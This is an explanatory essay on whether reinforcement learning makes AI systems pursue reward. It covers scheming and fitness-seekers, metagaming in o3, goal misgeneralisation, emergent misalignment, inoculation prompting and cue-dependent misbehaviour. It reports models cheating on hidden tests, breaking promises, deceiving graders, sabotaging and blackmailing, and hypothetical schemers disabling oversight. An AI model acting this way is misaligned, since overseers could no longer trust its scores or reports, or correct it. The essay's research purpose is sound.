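A dog that sits on command may do it out of habit or because it wants a biscuit. Similarly, an AI system trained by reinforcement learning, which earns high scores for good work, might come to want to do the work or to want the scores. Both sides of the debate about evolution accept that selecting for something need not produce minds that want it, but they draw opposite lessons. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that rewarding good behaviour may fail to produce good aims. Alex Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), concludes that trained agents need not become reward-maximisers and may instead acquire the behaviour that reward reinforced.

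Turner, an alignment researcher who credits conversations with Pope for the idea, uses evolution only as a counterexample. Evolution selected for fitness but did not produce people who seek fitness, so the common assumption that selecting agents for high reward produces agents that seek reward fails as a general rule. One exception is enough, even if evolution and AI training have little else in common. Turner adds that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies it, such as reaching the red door in Hubinger and colleagues' maze.

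### How reward changes a network

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He argues that reinforcement learning does not automatically produce such agents, and his reason is what reward does inside the training program. He has in mind policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms. One update goes like this:

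1. The network receives a situation s and gives a probability to each possible action.
2. The program picks an action a according to those probabilities.
3. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another network, gives the action a reward R.
4. For each parameter, the program calculates how a small increase would change the logarithm of the probability of a.
5. It changes every parameter in proportion to that slope and to the reward.

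In symbols, the change is

Δθ = η R ∇ ln π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability the network gave to the action, and θ and η are again the parameters and the learning rate. R is only a multiplier. A reward of 2 changes the parameters twice as much as a reward of 1, and a reward of 0 leaves them alone. In practice, developers usually subtract the average reward first, so that actions with below-average results become less likely. The network need not receive R as an input or contain anything that represents it.

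Suppose a robot passes some litter and either picks it up or rolls on. Its chance of picking it up is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

Here x₁ is 1 if the robot detects litter and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 if it expects a reward for the action and 0 otherwise. Both weights start at zero, so the robot has a 50 per cent chance of picking up the litter. It happens to pick it up and gets a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 1, each weight rises by 0.5 if its input was 1 and otherwise stays the same. The table compares a network that had no information about reward with one that expected it.

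| | No idea of reward | Expected a reward |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ after the update | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| w₂ after the update | 0 | 0.5 |
| Later chance of acting if there is litter but no expected reward | 62% | 62% |
| Later chance of acting if there is an expected reward but no litter | 50% | 62% |

Training has made the first network more inclined to collect litter, but not more responsive to reward. If it later learns that rewards exist, that knowledge won't yet affect its actions. The second network has become both more inclined to collect litter and more responsive to reward, because both inputs contributed to the rewarded action.

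Turner makes the same point about people. Someone who goes out for pizza with friends may think that the restaurant is nearby and that the evening will be fun. When the pizza tastes good, the brain reinforces the thoughts that led to eating it, which include thoughts about reward only if the person was having them.

He then asks what the litter robot would do if it discovered a button that delivers reward. Pressing it would reinforce button-pressing, so the robot would gradually stop collecting litter. A robot that cares about litter and foresees this has a reason not to press the button, just as a person who cares about their dog has a reason to refuse an addictive drug. Pope adds that the robot might still want to control the button to stop anyone changing its values, which would be a way of seeking power but not reward.

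One objection is that some reinforcement learning methods provably converge on whatever behaviour earns the most reward. Turner replies that the proofs assume far more exploration than any real agent could carry out. An AI that tried every possible action at least once would soon destroy itself. If the proofs applied to people, anyone who would find cocaine extremely rewarding would inevitably cross the world to get it.

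Turner accepts that agents can value reward, but he expected it to be a secondary motive in AI, because an agent would learn to value other things first. He thinks most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. Pleasure may not be the same as the brain's reward signal, but the example suggests that a learner can care about something close to reward.

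### When a system understands its training

That expectation assumed that agents know nothing about reward when reinforcement learning begins, but a language model has already read a great deal about it. In a later reply to critics, Turner says he had not appreciated this in 2022 and withdraws that part of his argument. A pretrained model resembles the second robot in the table because it may already represent the reward when it acts. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he used to, partly because models may imitate the many stories in which clever AIs chase reward. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer by itself.

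Flawed graders could strengthen the tendency to pursue reward. Suppose the second robot is also rewarded for covering a camera meant to check for litter, and that the same two weights govern this action. No litter is present, so x₁ is 0 and w₁ stays at 0.5, but w₂, the weight on the expectation of reward, rises from 0.5 to about 0.88. If graders reward many things, some of them unintended, the expectation of reward may be the only input that all the rewarded actions share. A system that understands its graders can then score well by aiming at the score, just as Samuelson and Swinkels's fully informed agent does best by aiming at descendants.

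High scores would still not show why the system pursued them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines natural selection acting on humans for far longer than it has, with technology held fixed. Contraception would no longer be new, and desires that led to few descendants would become rare. Some of the resulting people might value fitness itself. Others might value a close proxy for it, such as having as many biological children as possible. A third group might pursue fitness as a means to something else, like the founder of a dynasty who needs heirs to keep power in the family. All of them would have large families, so selection would not favor any group over the others. But if new technology then let people live forever, the founder would no longer need heirs and might stop having children.

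The thought experiment also weakens the usual lesson from contraception. Small modern families show only what happens soon after circumstances change, before selection has had time to respond. If developers keep training a system after discovering a mismatch, they may likewise end up with any of Carlsmith's three kinds of agent.

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. It asks which patterns of thought would cause an AI to act, during training, in ways that preserve those same patterns until people use the system. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, describes three candidates:

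- Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that leads directly to selection, such as reward.
- Schemers want something else in the long run, and they score well in training so that they will have the power to get it later.
- Kludges are collections of narrower motives that happened to earn reward, such as flattering users or making tests pass.

If all three are as good as possible at earning reward, they behave identically in training. Once people use the system, a schemer might disable its oversight, while a kludge is unlikely to pursue strategies very different from those that worked in training.

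Training favours reward-seeking when tasks are varied, graders have quirks, and the system is good at working out those quirks. A kludge does well when tasks are regular, because a few habits can then earn most of the reward. Suppose a kludge gets the reward in 95 per cent of tasks and fails in the rest, where graders want something unusual. Training will favour a reward-seeker that correctly judges what graders want 98 per cent of the time, but if it does so only 90 per cent of the time, training will favour the kludge.

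Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is a simple goal and that an agent can pursue it without reasoning about how it serves some further goal. A schemer has to work out why a high score now will serve its long-term aim, and it may lose reward whenever it gets this wrong. It also needs an aim that extends beyond training and some belief that its scores affect its future influence. However, almost any long-term aim would do, so training might produce a schemer in many ways.

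The behavioural selection model leaves out some causes that may be more important than those it includes. The follow-up post acknowledges that an AI might change its motives by reflecting on them, and that many human motives come from culture. It predicts that AI systems will develop a culture of their own once they can remember, communicate and learn for long enough.

An AI that wanted reward for its own sake would have adopted the criterion used to train it, whereas humans did not adopt fitness as their goal. Evidence of reward-seeking is therefore not evidence that AI repeats the human pattern. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, such an AI would be inner-aligned, at least literally. It could still be dangerous, because its developers want good work and use reward only to encourage it.

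### Cheating on tests

Current models often find ways to pass a test without doing the task. METR (2026), which evaluates leading AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

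The cheating made it almost impossible to measure the model's ability. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40). Excluding the cheated attempts gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and it warns that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

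METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents that attacked an outside company seemed to do so mainly to understand an evaluation's scorer.

Turner thinks people confuse two things when they call such behaviour "reward hacking". One is specification gaming, in which a system finds an unintended way to satisfy a test, for instance by writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. The other is reward optimisation, in which the system pursues the reward signal itself and would overwrite it with the largest possible number. He says almost all observed cases are specification gaming, which his 2022 essay was not about. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually led Claude towards altering its own reward function. By his count, Claude altered it in 8 of 33,000 trials.

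*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that leading models can also exploit tests they were never trained on, earning high visible rewards while doing badly on hidden safety objectives. The models may only have been trying to do what the tasks seemed to measure. But their earlier general training could already have given them a broader tendency to seek high scores.

Flawed tests therefore cannot show by themselves whether trained agents come to pursue their reward. A student who copies answers may want the grade, want to please their parents, or just be in the habit of copying.

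### Reasoning about graders

Some models write about their graders in the reasoning they produce before they answer. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied this in OpenAI's reasoning model o3, during a part of its reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its capabilities and came before any safety training. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about rewards, graders or oversight that lie outside the scenario the model has been given. In one survey about power-seeking, the model reasoned that "we only care about grade for this conversation".

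Metagaming increased during this training, in tests of both alignment and ability. The share of samples in which the model explicitly suspected it was in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although its training included no such tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where reasoning length stayed about the same. The model also searched its surroundings more often for a grader it assumed was there.

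The model's reasoning depended on the incentives. In one test, it learned that a high score would prevent its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. Its awareness of being tested rose sharply over training in this case, but not when a low score would prevent deployment.

Later safety training had mixed effects. In a test that tempted the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9 per cent of samples at the end of capabilities training to 2.7 per cent in the released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model acquired better motives or stopped writing down the old ones. In an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent.

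OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports more metagaming in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5 on a set of alignment-related tests, especially impossible programming tasks. Metagaming rose slightly over training overall but varied greatly between sets of tasks. OpenAI found almost none when it simulated ordinary use. This is reassuring about ordinary conversations, but models might do their most consequential work in long technical tasks that resemble their training.

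Written reasoning is ambiguous evidence of a motive. Turner points out that a model that writes about getting a higher reward may want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, but it may also only mean doing well, or be imitating what it has read about AI. Some relevant processing may never appear in the text. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence of this from Anthropic. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned. When researchers suppressed the representation of the grader inside Claude Fable 5, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. Representing the grader was therefore helping that model to score well, though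 Turner's litter robot could score well without doing so.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A better test is to change what a model believes its grader wants and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI did this by training models on invented articles, memos and other documents that described a grader's preferences. They avoided putting this information in the prompt because a capable model might have recognised the test and changed its behaviour.

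Changing beliefs about the grader alone gave misleading results. If a model learns that graders like a certain style of code, it may assume that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them. The documents therefore set two parties against each other. In one version, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and the company's leaders preferred double ones. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. If f is single quotation marks and R is how often the model uses them, the measure is

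R(grader prefers f, developer prefers not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, developer prefers f).

The result is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows the developer, and near zero if it keeps behaving as it did before.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but a model meant to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The unmodified model already leaned that way, and the training may not have removed the tendency.

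They then tested four stages of o3's capabilities training, using three harmless features of coding style. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the preference for the grader grew as training went on, whether the rival was the user, the developer or an invented European law. The results changed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader, which makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents. However, the increase was small or uncertain in two of the four main sets of tasks.

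Another test gave the model a reason to lie. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't finish its programming task without the tool. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
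|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early stage and multiplied them by about 68 at the late stage. The late model already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it read any documents. The documents that described an honest grader therefore had the larger effect, and they made the model behave better. This good behaviour was still fragile, because it depended on what the model thought would earn a high score. The pattern also appeared in a second test, which involved falsifying reports.

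Learning to cheat, which other studies link to broader misbehaviour, seems to strengthen this tendency. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to exploit flawed tests. It shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The increase was much smaller for a second model, Kimi K2.5, from 2 to 15 points.

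These results conflict with the simplest reading of Turner's argument, in which training reinforces behaviour without teaching the model to consider reward. The versions of o3 tested had no safety training, so the results don't show that the released model behaves this way. They also don't show that any model wants reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about what graders reward guide its behaviour, whatever its further reasons, so a schemer that thought good scores were useful would also count.

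To try to separate these motives, researchers could also convince the model that its scores no longer affect its training, its deployment or anything else, and then see whether it still tries to please the grader.

| What the model pursues | If it believes the grader and developer want opposite things | If it believes its scores no longer have any effect |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer wants | Follows the developer | Carries on as before |
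| Habits that earned reward | Keeps its habits | Carries on as before |
| Reward for its own sake | Follows the grader | Still seeks high scores |
| Influence later on | Follows the grader | Stops seeking high scores |

The second test would be hard to run on a capable model, because a schemer that suspected a trick would keep seeking high scores. Researchers might then mistake it for a model that wanted only reward.

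Turner has said what result would prove his prediction wrong. Given a clear choice between completing a task and getting a higher reward without completing it, a system would have to prefer the higher reward more than 70 per cent of the time, in many kinds of task. It would have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Its preference would also have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, not from instructions or examples that taught it to maximise reward. The late version of o3 doesn't meet this standard, because it broke its promise to finish the task and never had to choose between the task and the reward. But a system that behaved well only when it expected someone to grade it could still be dangerous, even if it didn't meet Turner's standard.

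Even a system that met the standard might be imitating the AI characters it had read about. Turner therefore proposes trying to reproduce the result with a model whose training text contained nothing about AI. If that model also came to prefer reward to the task, stories about AI could not be the cause.

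## What AI systems do outside their training conditions

Human evolution happened only once, but researchers can train many AI systems, change their circumstances and watch what each one does. These experiments directly test the central claim of the argument from evolution. They can show whether a system's behaviour departs from the training criterion, whether anyone could have predicted the departure, and how much harm it does, though most address only one or two of these questions.

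### Agents in games

The early demonstrations used simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before.

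This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent out of distribution but pursues a goal other than the intended one. It is direct evidence of divergence. It also weakens the objection that humans diverged from fitness only because selection acted on genomes rather than brains, because gradient descent acted directly on the CoinRun network and the network still learned a proxy.

In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, a standard agent still got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. If an agent that sought the coin would always get it, the standard agent covered only about 8 per cent of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score. Even that advantage may come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

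Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go to the coin in the tests. This changed what the agent learned even though an agent that ran to the end of every level would lose only about 0.9 per cent of the total reward. That figure assumes the agent would still hit some of the randomly placed coins by accident, at the replication's baseline rate.

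The change worked because the researchers knew which feature to vary. The training levels already had many different layouts, which had not helped. In a maze game like the one with the mouse and the cheese, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region near one corner. The agent kept using location as a proxy until that region was quite large.

In one maze experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The training reward was consistent with either choice, but the agents went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. They therefore had a consistent preference that researchers could discover by testing, though not from the reward alone.

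Examining the agent's internals could also mislead researchers. The CoinRun agent had two learned parts, an actor that chose its movements and a critic that estimated how much reward would follow. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. Anyone who relied on the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there.

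In another game, an agent collected keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, even though it didn't need them all.

### From harmless errors to costly ones

The same kind of failure can occur without reinforcement learning. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave the language model Gopher ten examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. In each example, the model asked the user for two unknown values and then gave the answer. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when the user asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and answered only after the user told it. Its instructions were to answer once all the values were known, but it behaved as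 if it had to ask at least one question first.

This departure was harmless, and Gopher picked up the habit from its prompt, without any change to its parameters. In another, more harmful case from Shah and colleagues, an agent in a simulated landscape had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. During training, it often had a partner that visited them in the correct order. When the researchers gave it a partner that used a wrong order, the agent kept following and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. It received its past rewards as an input, so it had enough information to detect the problem.

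Departures can also be hard to reverse. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. As the agent became more skilled, it cut down nearly all of them, earned almost no reward for a long time, and eventually learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once all of them were gone, the agent still cut down every tree, and further learning could not bring them back. Yudkowsky's worry about having no second attempt applies to cases like the second version.

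Shah and colleagues warn that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples are weak evidence of how often such failures occur. Their theory also does not predict which of the possible goals a system will learn.

A failure in a real product can be hard to classify. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. It may have learned to give informative answers to innocent questions and then done the same for harmful ones. But OpenAI had told the people who graded its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one, in which case the model was doing what it had been trained to do.

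### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained (fine-tuned) OpenAI's finished GPT-4o model on examples of insecure code given to users without warning. The model learned to write such code, but its answers to unrelated questions also began to express a willingness to kill people and a desire to take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

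The model wrote the insecure code that the examples called for, so it met its training criterion. Its behavior in areas the examples did not cover was surprising. The result is therefore mainly evidence about how predictable the effects of training are. It doesn't show that training on *good* examples produces bad aims, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) investigated how common the effect is. They note that Betley and colleagues' main figure, a 20 per cent rate of misaligned answers, came from eight questions selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

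To test for emergent misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 unfinished sentences that did not invite a harmful ending, such as one about what the speaker would do after a friend's betrayal. When a version of DeepSeek-V3.1 fine-tuned on secure code completed that sentence, the speaker ended the friendship. In the completion from a version fine-tuned on insecure code, the speaker tracked the friend down with a gun. Another AI model scored each completion from 0 to 10, and Schreiber and Goldstein measured emergent misalignment as the difference between the two versions' scores. The secure-code version serves as a baseline because any fine-tuning can make a model's behaviour somewhat worse.

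They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but it was far from universal among the 12 openly available models they tested.

| Result over two training runs | Models |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment in both | 2 |
| Emergent misalignment in one | 3 |
| No emergent misalignment | 7 |

The two models with consistent misalignment both had more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models were more susceptible overall (a correlation of 0.67). Testing small models may therefore give false reassurance about large ones.

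The misalignment also appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the insecure coding skill by the eighth of 40 steps, before its other behaviour had measurably worsened. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein counted misalignment as avoided if the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant, so they could have missed a small effect. With prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour, stopping early made little difference to one of the two most susceptible models.

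Insecure code may also be a relatively weak trigger for emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein cite another group that found none in a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code, but a rate of about 42 per cent when the same model was trained on medical data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates on unrelated questions of 26.8 per cent after fine-tuning on medical data, 34.5 per cent after finance data and 27.3 per cent after sports data.

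Some of the apparent patterns are artefacts. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an experiment in which a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but much of the effect came from a difference in the length of the training responses. When the researchers removed that difference and kept the meaning the same, they could make models misaligned and aligned again in repeated cycles. Misalignment is also difficult to measure. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and the usual measure does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

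Some models therefore do show this departure, but its size depends on the model, the data, the length of training and the judge. This fits the weak version of the argument better than the strong one.

### Why narrow training spreads

Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that a pre-trained model can already imitate many characters, and fine-tuning on bad examples makes it more likely to imitate a villain. Other researchers emphasise the intentions the examples imply, or features of the training process.

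*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* offers some support for a shared cause. The paper used ten fixed pairs of answers, one misaligned and one aligned, and measured how fine-tuning changed the probability of the misaligned answer relative to the aligned one. All three kinds of training data raised this relative probability in nine of the ten pairs. However, the misaligned answers came from the model fine-tuned on medical data, so the test may have favoured answers typical of that model.

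Removing unpleasant text from pre-training may not prevent emergent misalignment, even if the villain persona comes from human writing. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a comparison of four sets of pre-training data. Emergent misalignment appeared with all of them, including the one that produced the best-behaved model before fine-tuning.

Early evidence suggests that developers could predict part of the effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's internal activity on test questions before they fine-tuned it. They could use this activity to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be after fine-tuning. Unlike the aliens in Yudkowsky's thought experiment, the researchers could examine the model itself as well as its training.

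In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, however, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 911. A model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned. Nobody could have foreseen this by reading the numbers, so dense and apparently harmless training data don't guarantee a predictable result.

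### What a task seems to mean

Flawed rewards can produce the same kind of spread. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that as a model learned to cheat in real programming environments, it also began to deceive and sabotage. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers first gave the model hints about how to manipulate its rewards. Because the model needed those hints, the study doesn't show how often an ordinary training run would have the same result. But its setup is closer to real training than deliberately teaching a model to write insecure code.

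Stricter instructions not to cheat made the wider misbehaviour more likely. This makes sense if the way a task is described affects what a model learns from doing it. A model that cheats after being told not to is practising disobedience as well as cheating, whereas a model that takes the same shortcut with permission is still following its instructions.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this idea into a general technique. They train the model with an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then test it without that instruction. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When each example began with an instruction to always speak Spanish, the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals.

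They propose that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training does less to change how the model behaves in general. To estimate the size of this effect in a simplified case, suppose the model's probability of answering in Spanish is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the same formula used for the litter robot. For a Spanish training example, the slope of the loss with respect to z is this probability minus 1.

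| | Probability of Spanish | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.01 | 4.61 | −0.99 |
| Instruction to speak Spanish | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

With these invented probabilities, the instruction reduces the push towards Spanish to about a twentieth. The capitals are still surprising, so the model still learns them.

The technique also reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues tested it on three sets of training data: insecure code, cheating on tests, and answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. All three led to broader misbehaviour, even though the unusual tastes were not malicious. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the examples greatly reduced the misbehaviour in each case, and the models still learned the narrow task. An irrelevant instruction did not help, and neither did one that resembled a working instruction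 but left out the unwanted behaviour.

These results partly support both sides of the debate about the evolution analogy. Models trained on the same responses, with and without the instruction, behaved differently afterwards. So, as Yudkowsky maintains, knowing which behaviour training rewards is not enough to predict the result. But developers can use the context to influence what a model learns, whereas organisms had no comparable source of information about why natural selection favoured a behaviour.

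Inoculation has side effects, however. Tan and colleagues found that some instructions could still bring out broad misbehaviour in inoculated models, including "You write insecure code", which mentions no other bad behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also cites a study in which inoculation made two of six models more likely to comply with explicit requests for the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

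### Misbehaviour that depends on a cue

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined whether common remedies remove the problem or only conceal it. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 per cent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

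They then mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and tested the models on general questions, both in the standard way and with an instruction to put the answer in a small Python code template.

| Model | Insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, standard test | Misaligned answers, code template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
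| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Further training on up to 10,000 helpful conversations did not fully solve the problem either. Models that passed the standard test could still misbehave when the prompt contained a coding cue. Inoculated models reacted to instructions that resembled the original in form, sometimes even when they meant the opposite. Dubiński and colleagues mention that MacDiarmid and colleagues also found context-dependent misalignment after training their model on human preferences.

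Random testing can easily miss a problem like this. Suppose one prompt in a thousand contains the cue, and the model misbehaves in 22.3 per cent of those cases. A developer who tried 1,000 random prompts would have about an 80 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour.

Dubiński and colleagues nevertheless found that the remedies often eliminated misbehaviour in ordinary circumstances and made it less frequent when the cue was present. Inoculation also left less misalignment when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples that included reasoning, conditions closer to how Anthropic uses inoculation.

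These models behave well in one kind of situation and badly in another, as defenders of the argument from evolution expect a dangerous AI to do. But the researchers created this pattern by including bad examples in the training data, and the cues that triggered the bad behaviour resembled those examples. Fish, for instance, triggered it because the poisonous recipes contained fish. The experiments provide no evidence that a model trained only on good examples would turn bad when it gained power.

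### When good behaviour carries over

The same experiments contain evidence of good generalisation. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers on the standard test were misaligned, even when nine-tenths of its fine-tuning examples were insecure code. The remaining tenth, ordinary helpful conversations, was enough to protect its behaviour on questions outside the training data. In seven of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 models, training on bad code also had no measurable effect on conduct outside coding.

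Agents in games can generalise well too. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples and pick up shields against monsters. An agent trained on short games, in which there were almost always monsters, kept collecting shields in the longer test games after it had destroyed all the monsters. An agent trained on games four times as long, which included situations without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on games of the test length, which were eight times as long as the short ones.

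A learner can also correct itself in new surroundings without further rewards. *CoinRun* describes an algorithm called ACE that trained with the coin in its usual place and kept learning after the researchers moved the coin. ACE received no reward information in the new levels, but its agent turned back for coins that the standard agent missed.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* does not claim that emergent misalignment has a good counterpart, in which a little training in honest coding makes a model broadly kinder. This is only weak evidence against such an effect, because a model that already behaves well has little room to improve on these tests.

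Everyday use provides a much larger sample. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, point out that millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that were never in the training data, and that developers keep giving these systems new abilities, such as access to tools. Yet people rarely if ever catch the systems plotting to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues add that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5, as OpenAI released them, observed problems and fixed them.

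This is evidence that the departures in ordinary use are usually small. But Barnett and colleagues don't measure how often trained values hold in new languages, unfamiliar subjects or tasks that last for days. Similarly, good results in developers' own simulations of ordinary use, such as OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 Sol, are weak evidence of how a system behaves in rare situations where it has unusual opportunities.

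### Whether today's models can refute the argument

Barnett and colleagues mainly object that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory cannot be falsified. They think a theory of deep learning should make testable predictions about earlier systems too, though they don't demand an example of a hostile superintelligence. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee that models with today's abilities would be so easy to make friendly, then claimed that this had always been compatible with their theory. Barnett and colleagues compare the pair to someone who suspects that a colleague's homemade cookies are poisoned. Many motives could explain the cookies, and a murderous one is implausible without specific evidence.

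Barnett and colleagues also reject the evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares do offer, which includes Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on programming tasks, and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They argue that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all human failings, so these cases fit human drives better than alien ones.

In a point-by-point reply on the discussion site LessWrong, S.K. disagrees about how human the failures are. GPT-4o, for instance, developed a persona obsessed with spirals, which is not a common human vice. S.K. also thinks human-like drives would offer little comfort, since ordinary people have taken part in genocide. Research on emergent misalignment doesn't settle how human the failures are. Villains are familiar from human writing, but training a model to like out-of-tune recorder solos can also make it act like a villain,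 and people with that taste don't usually become villains.

S.K.'s more important reply is that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model that aimed to take over would gain nothing by trying. A friendly system and an unfriendly one that lacks the opportunity would therefore both behave well today. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay added that logical arguments imply some risks that may not appear until systems are very capable. He said that when researchers do produce risky behaviour in a laboratory, people dismiss it as artificial.

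This reply is reasonable, but if bad behaviour by current models would count in favour of the theory, good behaviour must count against it at least a little. Suppose someone gives the strong version a 50 per cent chance of being right. They think the chance that today's models would show serious misbehaviour in ordinary use is 30 per cent if it is right and 10 per cent if it is wrong. Seeing such misbehaviour would raise their estimate to 75 per cent, and not seeing it would lower their estimate to about 44 per cent. With numbers like these, the safe record of today's models is evidence against the strong version, though much weaker evidence than Barnett and colleagues suggest.

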